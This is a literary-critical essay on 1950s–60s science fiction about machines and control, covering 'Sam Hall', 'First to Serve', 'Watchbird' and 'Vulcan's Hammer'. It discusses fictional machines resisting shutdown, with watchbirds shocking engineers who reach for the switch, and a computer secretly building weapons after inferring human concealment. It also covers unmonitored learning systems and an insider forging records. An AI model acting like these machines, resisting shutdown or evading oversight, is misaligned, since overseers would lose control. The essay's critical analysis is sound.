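Thornberg, the chief technician, is a major in the Security Police and looks like a safe man. He lost a leg in one war, an enemy raid killed his wife, and his son Jack is an officer on Venus. His last examination under drugs turned up some doubts about government policy but no disobedience. Scanners check his hand and eye at the entrance to Matilda's hall and again at the armoured booth where an operator can rewrite any file, but nobody sees what he types once he is inside the booth.

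Thornberg first abuses this access to protect Jack. Security has arrested Jimmy Obrenowicz, the son of Thornberg's second cousin, on suspicion of treason, and a family connection with a traitor could ruin Jack's career. Thornberg spends an hour altering several generations of family records so that they no longer show Jimmy as a relative. He knows how because he has changed files for high officials. Those officials therefore know that the records can be false, but they seem to assume this happens only when they ask for it.

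Ashamed of disowning Jimmy, he remembers the ballad and decides to give the police a Sam Hall. Matilda has been running for 25 years, and a convincing citizen needs an entry for every day of them. Thornberg builds Hall's life out of places where no other evidence could exist:

- Hall came from Britain at the age of three, and wartime bombing destroyed both sets of his early papers, so his childhood rests on his own word.
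- He has a history of brawls and suspected burglaries, all recorded at police stations that were in the bombed districts.
- He spent four years labouring on a dam, among so many men that nobody would expect to remember him.
- He lives in cheap hotels that keep no records of their own once they have sent the details to Matilda.
- His tax returns are sketchy, which is normal, because the government does not audit the poor every year.

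Fingerprints and eye patterns are easy to make up, since the computer stores them as codes. Thornberg only has to avoid duplicating a real person's. The whole job takes a couple of hours. At this point he only wants to vent his frustration.

About a month later Thornberg hears that Jimmy has died in a prison camp, and the next day he attributes a murder to Hall. Somebody has killed a Security sergeant in New York, and the police are holding a mechanic with four children on weak evidence. Thornberg adds a blurred thumbprint to the record of the sergeant's collar, then inserts a laboratory report identifying the reconstructed print as Hall's. Security releases the mechanic with a heavy fine for owning illegal pamphlets and starts looking for Hall.

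After a bank robbery in Idaho, a clerk describes under hypnosis a brown-haired man with a small moustache. Thornberg changes the description to a dark man with a scar and a broken nose. Security asks the computer, Matilda, who fits, and it correlates the description with people's movements and produces one name. Matilda is working perfectly at this point, since its answer follows correctly from what Thornberg told it.

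### Why Security trusts the file

The officers who raid Hall's hotel find that no one there has heard of him. They decide that he must have punched a false entry into the hotel register while nobody was looking, rather than suspecting that something is wrong with the file. From then on, each failure to find him makes him seem more skilful to them.

Their routines make this mistake easy. Matilda has replaced the separate records that a dozen offices once kept, so officers often have nothing to check its data against. The police are too busy to telephone the laboratory and ask whether anyone there worked on a thumbprint. They do not question a witness twice, because interrogation under hypnosis is supposed to extract everything the witness knows. An interview that could expose Thornberg therefore exists only as a transcript in the machine he controls.

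Major Sorensen of the Investigation branch notices the problems. He tells Thornberg that Hall has no military training but carries out expert attacks, and has an IQ of 110 but escapes every trap. Nobody remembers Hall, and no captured rebel knows him. Sorensen has also found the ballad, and wonders whether the man got an alias into the records. He then proposes that the rebels have learned to erase memories and disguise a person's mind from the loyalty tests, and asks Thornberg to search Matilda for evidence that this is possible.

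This puts Thornberg in charge of assessing his own forgery. He privately concludes that no such technique could exist yet, but his report calls the idea plausible. To support it, he alters the scientific data and picks experts who are likely to rely on Matilda instead of looking up the original sources. The government diverts scientists to the problem, but the damage to the loyalty tests is more serious. Security's officers now think a clever enough rebel could fool an interrogation, which was their only source of information that did not depend on the files.

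Sorensen is a rebel himself and made up the theory on purpose. An honest investigator with his list of oddities might well have caught Thornberg soon. Security failed partly because it trusted the file and partly because a second insider was running the inquiry, which complicates the usual moral about officials who trust a computer over what they can see.

Meanwhile, the real underground adopts Sam Hall's name. Raiders free the inmates of a prison camp and leave his compliments, and somebody writes the name on walls from New York to San Diego. Thornberg still plants reports, but most now come from other people.

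### Suspicion turns inward

When civil war breaks out the following summer, one imaginary gunman no longer matters much, so Thornberg decides to attack officials' trust in one another. He picks Lindahl, the Undersecretary of Defense, because the policeman who last watched Lindahl's house has since died and cannot contradict a false report. The policeman had reported that Lindahl stayed in with his papers. Thornberg changes the report to say that a stocky, dark-haired man in a mask visited and talked quietly for three hours. The signalman who sent the original will deny the new version, but Security no longer believes what people say under hypnosis.

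Two days later Security asks for a check on Hall, which turns up Lindahl's name, and Lindahl disappears. His friend Hoheimer, the Secretary of Defense, is next, because a forged entry lists Hall as a former janitor of his building. Hoheimer's brother is a general in Security, and a check on the brother's staff finds five days missing from the record of his chief field agent. Security shoots the agent. The accusations spread through relatives, business partners and friends to an arms factory, an oil plant and the board that coordinates war production. One official on that board comes under suspicion even for doing a good job, since he may be waiting for a signal.

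Eventually a brigadier named Gale denies having left his missile base, and three of his officers confirm it. Security asks Records whether the computer could have made a mistake. Records replies, "No possibility of error exists except in information received." This is true but doesn't help Security, which never finds out who supplied the information. Othman was in a similar position when he relied on Multivac for news of a threat to Multivac. Security tries to arrest everybody on Gale's base, the base opens fire, and Gale calls in the rebels.

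Thornberg's fraud also kills people who have done nothing except serve a bad government, and he does not dwell on them. He feels sorry for the signalman for a moment, then decides that ending the war before Jack gets home matters more. He first used the method to get a mechanic out of a cell, without ever learning whether he was innocent, and by the end he is using it to send others to the cells.

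Security eventually comes for Thornberg. He holds up an ordinary ball and tells the squad that it is a trigger, and that Matilda will erase every file if he lets go. When the leader takes aim, one of his own men shoots him.

Security did guard against insiders. It scanned Thornberg at the door, drugged him, rated him and reserved the right to test him again at random, though he thinks he won't be called for years. These checks cover who he is and what he thinks, but not what he does in the booth. They also depend on the people who carry them out. Sorensen says afterwards that the rebels got a few men into Security, who then passed one another on the loyalty tests.

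The story gives a reason to doubt that a rule requiring two people to be present would have helped. Thornberg worries that he is spending too much time alone, so he calls up the files on the leading officials in front of two assistants and tells them the work is top secret. His chief engineer, Rodney, guesses that the government is investigating its own leaders, and keeps quiet.

### What should happen to Matilda

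After the victory Thornberg asks Sorensen what the rebels, who call themselves Libertarians, will do with the computer. Sorensen says he would like to take it apart at once, but the new government needs it to find certain wanted people, and the country could not survive without some of its practical information. They will copy that information, erase the rest and blow up the building. Thornberg will sit on the board that settles the details.

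The people who want to destroy Matilda want to incapacitate future rulers, including themselves, and nobody suggests that the machine deserves destruction. Howell writes in a review that Matilda is destroyed, but the story ends with the machine still running and the new government about to use it for a manhunt. Stoddard, more accurately, thinks a reader can take the ending as hopeful, because one man disrupted a police state, or as doubting that anybody can really get rid of such a state. The doubt seems well founded, because Sorensen's reasons for keeping the machine are sensible and he gives no date for the demolition.

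Anderson claimed in his note that the story had at least forecast computer crime. This is fair if the crime is fraud by a trusted employee, since Thornberg doesn't break into anything and relies mostly on knowing which facts nobody else can check. In 1996, Howell saw in the story the same concerns that campaigners for electronic privacy were raising. Neither man offers evidence that the story influenced those campaigners. The story is also about more than privacy, because people are harmed first by true information stored in Matilda and later by false information.

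### Three ways to build a soldier

"First to Serve" consists mostly of a robot's diary, followed by the letters and memos of the people who disposed of it. The robot's official name is Prototype Mechanical Man I, or Pimmy. Engineers assemble it in August 1974 at a research centre shared by the American armed services. On its first day it listens to the project engineer, Victor Heywood, read a paragraph aloud, compares the sounds with the page, and teaches itself to write, though not well.

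The services all want robot soldiers but cannot agree on what a good soldier is. Some officers want perfect obedience, while others want a robot that can think its way out of trouble but never rebels. Heywood builds one robot with almost every human ability and fits it with fifteen pounds of switches, or "cutoffs", so that he can remove abilities one at a time and test each version. His assistant, Russell, explains what they have found.

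With its individuality switched off, Pimmy only reacts to commands. The engineers call this version a zombie, and it is so slow that Russell expects it to last only thirty seconds in combat. He blames the speed of electricity in a circuit, which isn't convincing, since the complete Pimmy obeys the same physics. A better reason would be that a robot with no initiative has to wait for an order before each movement. Schlock Value's review *"First to Serve" by Algis Budrys* treats this version as remote-controlled and points out that military drones have since made remote control work. Russell, however, only compares the zombie with the old remote-controlled exhibition robots and does not say that an operator is steering it.

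The second version, the slave, keeps its intelligence but has no will of its own. An officer can send it on patrol and it will choose the best way to carry out each step, but it has no reason to do anything beyond its orders. If the officer has gone when it returns, it has nobody to report to and would let the enemy walk past it. After an armistice, thousands of slaves would sit where they were until technicians came to change their instructions. Somebody could write orders covering every possibility, but Russell cannot imagine fighting a war that way.

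This leaves Pimmy with everything switched on, which could replace anyone from a kitchen hand to the general staff. Russell believes it would pursue the same goals as its commanders, but says they still couldn't trust it because it would probably do so in ways they did not understand. They will allow only one complete Pimmy, for tests.

Heywood concludes that nothing is wrong with the robot and that people will have to change. He is probably right about the specifications, but he dismisses the fear too quickly. When Ligget, a new assistant, asks what would happen if such robots decided they were better fit to run the world, Heywood replies that they are. He has no plan for checking what a free Pimmy does, so he is offering the generals autonomy without monitoring. As the Schlock Value review notes, no one in the story defends robot soldiers by arguing that they might keep human soldiers alive.

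### An agent under every bench

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have undercover men in the laboratory, who watch the engineers and one another. Heywood and Russell call them all "CIC", after one of the agencies, probably the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps. The two suspect that Ligget, who solders wires, is an undercover man. Russell breaks down under the strain. He knows that the services will shut the project down if they don't get their perfect soldier, and also if they learn that Pimmy is the perfect soldier. While explaining this, he begins to rave about eyes under every bench, and he goes into hospital with little chance of coming out.

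Ligget takes over Russell's job and investigates like a detective. Alone with Pimmy, he secretly repeats the engineers' old tests, presumably to see whether they lied about the results, which they had not. He orders the robot to forget each session, but the order has no effect and the robot writes everything down. Pimmy has already worked out from Ligget's face and manner that he is a spy, and tells Heywood so.

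After three weeks Ligget notices that the latest tests are no different from the earlier ones and accuses Heywood of sabotage. He suggests several reasons, including politics, a bad conscience about war work, and incompetence, but misses the actual one, which is that the orders cannot be carried out. Heywood loses his temper and tells him. Ligget shows his badge, but another agent, who has been listening next door, comes in with a different badge and claims the prisoner. More men are waiting in the corridor, and they all leave arguing about jurisdiction.

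Ligget's suspicion has some basis. Heywood has been running tests he knows are pointless and hiding his real conclusion from those in authority while he looks for a way to change their minds. He is an insider concealing information, though his concealment is much milder than Thornberg's. The agents could have learned all of it two weeks earlier, because Russell explained the whole dilemma in front of Pimmy on an August evening and Pimmy recorded it in the diary, but Ligget tests the robot repeatedly and never asks what it has heard.

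Security would believe Matilda's files, which were full of lies, over the word of three officers, while the agents in the laboratory ignored Pimmy's truthful diary. Neither service had a good way to tell whether a machine's record was reliable. Security asked the computer's own staff, and the agents around Pimmy didn't ask because they were too busy with human motives.

McCarthy had begun his Fort Monmouth inquiry the previous autumn, so readers in May 1954 could easily have thought of engineers they had seen in the news. The story does not show whether Budrys had them in mind.

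### A concrete block in the Patuxent River

No more than two nights after the quarrel, Ligget comes back to the laboratory drunk. He calls Heywood a traitor and tells Pimmy that it is next. He asks whether it knows what "they" are going to do to it, and adds, "You'll have lots of time to think it over." He then makes a speech about flesh and blood crushing everything that stood in its way. After that, the diary contains only a goodbye to Heywood and Russell.

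The rest of the story is told in official letters. On 21 September Heywood's successor, Blalock, reports that workmen have finished casting the robot into a block of concrete, which is on its way to the Patuxent River. The workmen left a hole for the cable through which Blalock's staff recorded the diary, and filled it afterwards. Four days later Hall, the director, mentions in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that Pimmy wrecked the laboratory and killed Ligget. The story never shows what happened. The Schlock Value review supposes that Ligget attacked the laboratory and Pimmy defended it, but Hall blames the robot for the damage.

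Pimmy had harmed nobody while the agents were investigating it, but it had killed a man by the time it went into the river. Even so, the officials don't call the block a punishment. Hall says that the killing was an accident, and that the robot forgot it because it was not supposed to happen. He worries about this as a design fault that "might present difficulties in a war". He also suspects that Heywood was right about what a fighter Pimmy would make, but decides, "we can't take the chance." He is acting on a prediction, so the block is a means of incapacitation, and the motive is fear. Ligget's threat supports this reading, because before he died he was already gloating about whatever the authorities were planning for Pimmy.

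Storage is a less likely reason for putting the robot in a river, because an army that wanted to keep its prototype could have locked it up somewhere dry or used the cutoffs. The Schlock Value reviewer wonders why the army chose a river and guesses that somebody might want the robot back one day. He also assumes that the army could not destroy it, though no one in the story says so.

The difference may not matter much to Pimmy. It was awake and talking the morning workmen sealed the block, and none of the documents mentions switching it off. Russell had said that such a robot needs no food or water and can run for as long as it has a pebble-sized piece of plutonium. If nobody disconnected the power, Ligget was telling the truth about how long it would have to think. Like Dorothy Bailey, Pimmy gets no trial, and its keepers' precaution is harsher than most criminal sentences.

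Blalock recommends using Pimmy's diary as evidence at Heywood's trial, on the grounds that the robot was "incapable of deceit" and that its account proves Heywood meant no treason. Hall's letter weakens this argument, because a robot that forgets killing a man can be truthful and still give an incomplete account. The diary is ambiguous about what Pimmy remembers. Pimmy writes that it hears Ligget is no longer around, which sounds like real ignorance, but it also tells whoever is recording that they know about the rest.

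Hall lets Heywood go, since there was probably nothing to prove. Heywood returns to New York to write science fiction and play cards. Blalock goes back to working on the zombie and the slave in an improvised laboratory, and reports that his first search for any other kind of robot has been extremely discouraging. A notice to sailors lists the block as a hazard at very low tide.

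## Robert Sheckley's “Watchbird”: learning machines that nobody monitors

The officials in "First to Serve" sink a robot in a river because they fear what it might do if it thought for itself. The American government in Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (*Galaxy*, February 1953) has no such fear. It orders thousands of flying machines that learn from experience and sends them over every city and town to prevent murder, but within weeks they are killing farmers who try to bring in the harvest.

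Sheckley was 24 and had published his first story nine months earlier. The radio series *Tales of Tomorrow* adapted "Watchbird" almost at once, using it as the opening episode on 1 January 1953, according to Tangent Online's *Watchbird*.

### Five conditions and a network

A police captain who has read about the watchbirds in the Sunday papers explains how they came about. Scientists found that murderers give off an unusual brain wave just before they kill, and that their glands behave oddly. The first detector was too big to move. Smaller ones in police stations worked, but the police could not reach the crime in time. So engineers put the detector into a flying machine and armed it with an electric shock.

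Some murderers show none of these signs. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers with a government contract, has testified that watchbirds will stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders unless they have "learning circuits", which let a machine revise its own definitions from experience. At the last meeting before production, he objects to the circuits anyway. The government's representative reminds him of his own figure and says it would be unfair to let innocent people die because of a philosophical worry.

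This argument is strong, because the restricted model would leave about thirty of every hundred intended victims to die, and Gelsen's only objection is a feeling that some decisions belong to people. The police are already cutting the homicide squad to a skeleton crew and moving men to larceny, which weakens the reply he might have made, that detectives could keep working on the remaining 30 per cent.

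Macintyre, Gelsen's chief engineer, lists the five conditions built into every watchbird:

1. Its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without those changes.
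5. A watchbird can detect these by using any data that bear on the definition in condition two.

Conditions four and five are for the learning circuits, part of a design that Macintyre calls foolproof. Each watchbird immediately sends whatever it learns to all the others, so a mistake by one becomes a mistake by thousands.

When Gelsen points out that nobody is monitoring the machines, Macintyre answers that they have no more consciousness than a thermometer, which doesn't address the lack of monitoring. The company receives reports on the watchbirds' results, and those from the first week are wonderful. But nobody reads the information the machines exchange, so nobody can see a definition change until a watchbird has acted on it.

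### From a gunman to a butterfly

A watchbird first stops a frightened thief who is about to shoot a grocer. The shock knocks him down and his shot misses. The next person is Greco, a hired killer who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no warning signs. A watchbird recognises what he is doing from data the network has collected. It knocks him down twice, and when he still tries to aim, it kills him. The learning circuits do what the government bought them to do, and violent crime falls by half and then falls again.

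Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen guesses that the machines now count killing animals as murder, and tells the packers to mechanise, adding that he never liked that business himself. The Late Enlightenment's *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013), an essay on automatic law enforcement in fiction, picks out this moment. Gelsen, who had doubts about the watchbirds, can suddenly make a whole industry change because he disapproves of it, and he doesn't seem reluctant to do so.

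Next, a watchbird breaks up an execution and knocks down the warden and two guards. One guard protests that an execution isn't murder. Under condition two it is, because the definition does not mention law, guilt or a court's sentence, so the machine cannot tell a punishment from a crime.

Watchbirds soon stop a farmer from whipping his horse, a hunter from shooting a deer, and fishermen from fishing, including one whose family is starving. An old man stalking a fly with a newspaper gets a mild shock, which kills him because he has a weak heart. A patient dies because a watchbird will not let the surgeon make an incision. A driver who wants a nap cannot turn off his engine, because a car, like a watchbird, is made of metal and runs. The machines decide that grain is alive, and that the Earth is too, which puts an end to ploughing. They kill wolves for hunting rabbits, rabbits for eating vegetables,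 and a butterfly for interfering with a rose.

*The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks* (Pullman, 2020) argues that the definition was too broad from the start, because it protects any living organism when it should have protected human beings. Most of the cases support this. Read literally, condition two covered the slaughterhouse worker from the first day, and the word "maltreats" already covers the horse. The mistake did no harm at first because the watchbirds looked only for a murderer's brain waves and glands, which a man who kills cattle for a living presumably doesn't have. The learning circuits removed this limit, which nobody knew they were relying on, by letting the watchbirds look for anything that fitted the definition. The watchbirds stretch the meaning of "living organism" only when they apply it to themselves, the cars and the Earth.

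Gelsen was right to distrust the learning circuits, but not because they would give the machine a "pseudo-consciousness", as he claimed. *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a review on the University of Sydney blog Theory and Practice, more accurately blames the combination of learning and absolute literal-mindedness.

Macintyre eventually sees that everyone had expected the watchbirds to think as people do. He wants to give them a list of things that look like murder but aren't. Gelsen says people would first have to know what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds. Defining murder is a real difficulty, since the list would have to cover surgery, execution and self-defence as well as fishing. But Gelsen is wrong that a definition would make the watchbirds unnecessary. People who could define murder perfectly would still arrive too late to prevent it, which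 was why they built the machines. Jesse Willis, writing for SFFaudio, takes the difference between killing and murder to be the story's real subject and thinks Sheckley never meant the technology to be plausible.

The watchbirds also keep a count of murders, which rises every time they widen the definition of murder. They conclude that mild shocks have failed and begin shocking to kill. The same machines define the offence, count the offences and judge their own success, and no human checks the figures. The watchbirds also ignore starvation, even when they have caused it by stopping the harvest, because their definition covers only violent acts.

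### Why the engineers cannot switch them off

Washington orders a temporary shutdown, but Macintyre says it won't be easy because the watchbirds have no central control. Each one returns to its factory once a week for a check-up, and engineers have to turn it off there by hand, so the job would take at least a week.

The president of Monroe, a rival firm, gets about a quarter of his machines this way. Then Gelsen goes to his own repair room to ask why work has stopped and finds the senior control engineer on the floor, regaining consciousness after trying to turn off a watchbird. Gelsen insists that watchbirds have no sense of self-preservation, but then works out that the others must have learned of the shutdowns at Monroe's plant. Being switched off stops a watchbird from functioning, just as death stops an animal, so they inferred that they were living organisms and that an engineer reaching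 for the switch was a murderer. They stop coming back because the order to prevent murder is stronger than their built-in order to return.

The watchbirds derive their instinct to survive from their main purpose, so it outranks the order to come in for repairs. Nobody built it into them, whereas Asimov's robots have one by design, as the lowest of their three priorities. Shutting the watchbirds down one at a time also let the remaining ones learn from the shutdowns, which turning them all off in the same second would have prevented.

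In the comments on Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* (2013), a post that reprinted the argument over the learning circuits, one reader grouped "Watchbird" with other stories whose inventors can't or don't bother to build in a kill switch. Another said that the testing would never pass "the laugh test". The first complaint is not quite accurate, because the watchbirds have a switch and it works on a quarter of Monroe's machines, but they can stop people from using it. The complaint about testing is fair. The police captain has read some test results, and one manufacturer boasts about a test of the watchbirds' resourcefulness, but apparently nobody tested what a group of them would do near a farm after teaching one another for a month.

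### The Hawks

Macintyre expects that without repairs the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year. By then people will have run out of food. He remembers that Australia got rid of most of its rabbits with a germ that attacked only rabbits, and Gelsen tells him to work on that idea. The result is the Hawk, a faster and stronger flying machine with better armour, insulation against shocks, and learning circuits designed for hunting.

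At a second meeting, Gelsen says that the Hawks will be worse than the watchbirds, and proposes letting the watchbirds run down by themselves. The others nearly riot, and the government's representative warns that refusing to build Hawks will be treason. Gelsen turns out to be right about the Hawks, but his own plan is hard to defend because he can't answer the question he had asked Macintyre about what everybody would eat in six months.

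The Hawks shoot down 72 watchbirds one day and only 50 the next, because each watchbird that falls transmits to the others some information about how it was shot down. Macintyre is cheerful, since Hawks learn faster than watchbirds. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone. The engineers, in their hurry, left out the "restricting circuits" that would have limited the Hawks' targets. In the last lines, a Hawk closing in on a watchbird discovers that there are other kinds of living organism and that it has to murder them too.

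Several reviewers predicted the ending. Matthew Wuertz, in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, February 1953*, found the theme too familiar, though he acknowledged that it is hard to judge how original such an old story was. The blog SFF Remembrance compares the ending to that of Sheckley's "The Leech" (1952), where the solution is also likely to cause a bigger problem. This is a reasonable criticism of the plot, but Gelsen's argument is sound even if the ending is predictable.

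### Does every policing machine need another?

Gelsen reasons, roughly, that a machine that hunts another machine has to keep up with it. If the prey learns, the hunter has to learn at least as fast, and if the prey is too quick for a human controller, the hunter has to make its own decisions. The hunter then has everything that made the prey dangerous, as well as better weapons. Anybody who wants protection from it must build another machine that is at least as independent, and so on without end. In Pullman's extension of this argument, ever more capable machines wipe out humanity and then break down one by one because nobody is left to repair them. He attributes that outcome to Sheckley, but Sheckley's story ends well before it.

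The argument against remote control depends on three assumptions, and the one about speed is the strongest. A person steering a Hawk by radio would probably lose a dogfight against a watchbird. But someone too slow to steer it might still be quick enough to choose the area it patrols and to ground it every evening. Gelsen's colleagues had a good reason to reject steering by hand, but they rejected remote control altogether.

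In *Droning On*, the novelist Foster (2022) recommended "Watchbird" after the company Axon proposed a drone that carries a taser. He noted that a person would fly it, but thought it would be fairly simple to program such a drone to find and stun a suspect by itself. He saw a resemblance between the two but did not claim that Sheckley had influenced Axon.

The story also assumes that nobody can stop a Hawk without its cooperation. But a Hawk with two weeks of power and no way to recharge would come down regardless of what it had learned. The watchbirds already have such a limit, but it is a year, which is far too long.

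Macintyre's rabbit germ is an even better counterexample. In his account, it is useful because it can attack only rabbits. It is no cleverer or more independent than they are. The engineers borrowed the idea of a natural enemy but left out the restriction to one kind of target, which made the germ safe.

Nobody in the story tries telling the watchbirds that they are not alive, although they accept new definitions from one another all day. Sheckley doesn't say whether a human could send them that message. If a human could, so could a saboteur, and Thornberg's career in "Sam Hall" suggests how much damage an insider can do to a system that accepts whatever it receives.

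The regress can therefore be avoided, but most of the ways to avoid it require somebody to build a limit into the machine before it leaves the factory. When the government orders the Hawks, parts of the country are suffering famine and the representative wants the assembly lines running within a week. Gelsen's warning is more convincing as a prediction about people in a hurry than as a law about machines. The Late Enlightenment compares a Hawk that turns on people to an auto-immune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body, and this comparison doesn't depend on an endless series.

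### Who is responsible

Macintyre defends the watchbirds by saying that they have no will, and the narrator agrees. They feel no hope, no fear of failure and no sense of accomplishment. Strange Horizons says that the "Frankenstein theme", meaning the hidden dangers and costs of science, dominates the story. In that broad sense it does, but the watchbirds never rebel. They continue to follow condition one. A machine without a will can still hurt people, as a car can, and unlike cars, the watchbirds pass on what they learn to every other watchbird in the country.

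If the watchbirds have no will, it makes no sense to blame them, and nobody in the story does. The Hawks are there to incapacitate them. The remaining candidates for blame are the people who ordered, designed and built the watchbirds. The president of Monroe says that it was a government project and that the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial". The representative replies that this needn't concern them now. Gelsen is struck by how willing these men were, a few weeks before, to take the credit for saving the world. He is not entirely consistent either. He told Macintyre early on that he felt morally responsible because he manufactured the machines, but when several dozen lawsuits reach him he sends them to the government. By the end of the story, no court has decided who is liable. In the last scene Gelsen tells Macintyre, "It's me. It's everyone." It is generous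 of him to share the blame, but the family of the surgeon's patient need somebody in particular to answer for the death.

The watchbirds impose penalties on people. Before they go into service, one policeman asks how a man can hang for a murder he hasn't committed, and another asks whether that means nobody will arrest him. The captain doesn't know how the authorities will resolve this, and they never do. Greco and the old man with the newspaper both die without a trial.

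The Late Enlightenment sides with Gelsen, though it acknowledges the case for the machines. Human enforcers with interests of their own have always been the weak point of the law, so a machine that applies it evenly might look like progress. Macintyre says much the same when he points out that nobody can bribe a watchbird. The essay's objection is that a rule can have results its makers did not foresee, and these enforcers act at once and cannot be called back. The execution scene supports this objection, because a prison guard who might take a bribe would also have listened when somebody explained that he was making a mistake.

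Sheckley's own views are harder to determine. SFF Remembrance says it is unclear whether he opposed the death penalty, since the watchbirds save a condemned man and later let a patient die, and complains that his satire can read as nihilism. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Sheckley, Robert* also finds nihilism in his early work, beneath the conventional storytelling. Gelsen comes closest to speaking for Sheckley. At the second meeting, he advises using machines, "but not as judges and teachers and fathers". He leaves wondering whether he knows what he means, then returns to his plant to build Hawks.

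## Philip K. Dick and Frank Herbert: restricting what a computer knows and where it is built

The manufacturers in "Watchbird" look for a way to control their machines only after thousands of them are in the air. In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), people take precautions earlier. The head of Dick's world government hides a rebellion from the government's computer because he fears how it would respond. Herbert's scientists want a conscious machine, but they have it built on a spaceship far from Earth and give one crew member secret orders to destroy the ship if the machine turns out to be dangerous.

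### Hiding a rebellion from Vulcan 3

Dick's agent received the first version of *Vulcan's Hammer* in April 1953, or possibly a year later. If the earlier date is right, the first version comes from the same year as "Sam Hall" and "Watchbird". *Future Science Fiction* printed the story in 1956. In 1960 Donald Wollheim of Ace Books proposed expanding it into a novel. Dick told his agent that the printed story was "a botched job" with a terrible ending, though he thought the first third had good ideas. He wrote the longer version that spring.

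The novel is set in 2029. The world Dick made's *Vulcan's Hammer*, a guide to the characters and setting, explains that an atomic war ended in 1992 and that a year later the nations agreed to give absolute power to computers, which they considered objective and impartial. An organisation called Unity carries out the computers' decisions through eleven regional divisions, each with its own director. The current computer, Vulcan 3, is in a stronghold deep under Switzerland, and according to Worlds Without End's *Vulcan's Hammer*, only one man has access to it. He is Jason Dill, the managing director, who is also fond of the obsolete Vulcan 2 and still consults it by making punch cards and waiting up to a day or so for a printed reply.

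A movement called the Healers wants to overthrow Unity. Vulcan 2 advises Dill not to tell Vulcan 3 about them, because Vulcan 3 might order a mass execution. Dill controls what information goes into Vulcan 3, so he leaves out any mention of the Healers.

Dill has a reasonable case for withholding information from Vulcan 3. The law gives the computer's decisions absolute force, so no official has the authority to refuse if it orders a massacre. Dill can't overrule it, but he can try to keep it from ever considering one.

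But Unity needs an answer to the question. Vulcan 3 is supposed to make policy for the whole planet, and it has none for the most serious threat to the government. A machine that schedules trains could do without political news fairly easily, but one that governs needs to know about anything that affects food, factories or public order, and a rebellion affects all three. Even a narrower restriction may not last, since Asimov's NS-2 robots were made without certain knowledge of physics and learned it from the technicians.

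Dill also has to keep other people's questions from the computer. William Barris, the director for North America, wants to know what Vulcan 3 intends to do about the Healers, but passing on his question would reveal to the computer that the Healers exist. Dill therefore withholds it, and to Barris, who gets no answer, the computer seems to be hiding something. The back cover of the 1976 Arrow edition of *Vulcan's Hammer* describes the situation as Barris sees it: the computer ignores every question about the Healers, and he starts to wonder who has infiltrated the government.

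### What the gaps reveal

Vulcan 3 notices that something is missing from its data and works out that its human staff are concealing a rebel movement.

Suppose, for example, that rebels burn down a grain store. Dill can remove the report of the attack, but less grain will still reach the cities, the police will move men into the district, and Unity will need to replace any officials who died. If he leaves those figures in, Vulcan 3's data will show effects without a cause. If he takes them out, its plans for grain and police will be wrong, and the gap in its data will be larger. After enough of these incidents, a machine that is good at finding patterns will suspect that they have the same cause.

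Dill could try inventing a harmless cause for each event, but that would be far more work than deleting reports. The false facts would also have to agree with one another, as would any given to Asimov's Machines. Thornberg managed this in "Sam Hall", but only for one obscure labourer. Dill would have to forge the daily history of a rebellion in many countries for as long as it lasted.

Vulcan 3 decides that the concealment is a threat and starts building weapons. The Arrow cover calls it "self-servicing", and a computer that maintains itself needs tools and materials. Vulcan 3 uses them to make armed flying machines, the hammers of the title. Dill has restricted what the computer knows but not what it can make, and he doesn't find out about the weapons in time because he has been watching its inputs. Fantasy Literature's review *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick* describes how, as Unity officials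 die and unidentified weapons appear, it gradually becomes clear that somebody other than Unity and the Healers is fighting.

By the time Vulcan 3 turns violent, its own staff have been deceiving it about a movement that wants to destroy it, so its violence doesn't prove that Vulcan 2 was right or that Vulcan 3 was always going to kill people. Nobody finds out what it would have done if Dill had told it the truth at the beginning. It might have ordered the massacre anyway, but the secrecy may have helped convince it that it could not rely on people and had to defend itself.

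Vulcan 2 also has a motive for its advice that Dill doesn't know about. It feared that Vulcan 3 would replace it, and it had set up the Healers to overthrow its successor. Keeping Vulcan 3 ignorant gives the rebels time to grow. Dill thinks he is preventing a massacre, and he may be, but he is also unknowingly protecting a coup. Unlike the officials who relied on Multivac, he can consult a second computer, but it has a stake in the answer, and he never checks its advice against anything else.

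### Treason against a computer

Barris and Dill soon suspect each other, Barris because his questions have gone unanswered and Dill because he has received a letter about an earlier contact between Barris and the Healers. Each could clear up the other's doubts only by revealing a secret. Then an attack wrecks Vulcan 2, which could have confirmed that it had advised Dill to keep quiet. The two men eventually compare what they know and make peace, but by then Vulcan 3 is acting on its own.

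At an extraordinary meeting of the directors in Geneva, Dill faces a charge of treason for withholding data from Vulcan 3. The charge is true, because the nations gave power to the computer, and by choosing what it could know, Dill has been deciding the world's policy on the Healers himself. His motive was humane, but nobody had authorised him, and the other directors could not have checked whether he was right, because only he could see both the data that came in and the data he passed on.

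Anyone who controls a computer by limiting its information has to keep this secret from everyone who might tell the machine. In Unity that means all eleven directors, who then can't supervise the policy because they don't know it exists. Thornberg used a similar power against his government and Dill believes he is serving his, but their actions would look much the same to an outsider.

The meeting turns into a fight, and Dill dies in it. Dill, who lied to Vulcan 3, is the only person in the book who faces a formal accusation over the computer. Some of the directors side with Vulcan 3 and others join the Healers. Barris escapes to New York, finds the Healers' leader, Father Fields, and plans an attack that destroys the computer. The rebels are fighting a war to stop Vulcan 3 from killing people and to end its rule, so destroying it is incapacitation.

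Worlds Without End calls the ending predictable and anticlimactic. Fantasy Literature enjoyed the book more but cites two harsher judgements: David Pringle, a Scottish critic, thought it very minor, and Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin ranked it among his two worst science-fiction novels. The ending is also weak because the early chapters raise the difficult question of how people could keep a computer they need but dare not give information to, and the attack on the stronghold removes the computer without answering it.

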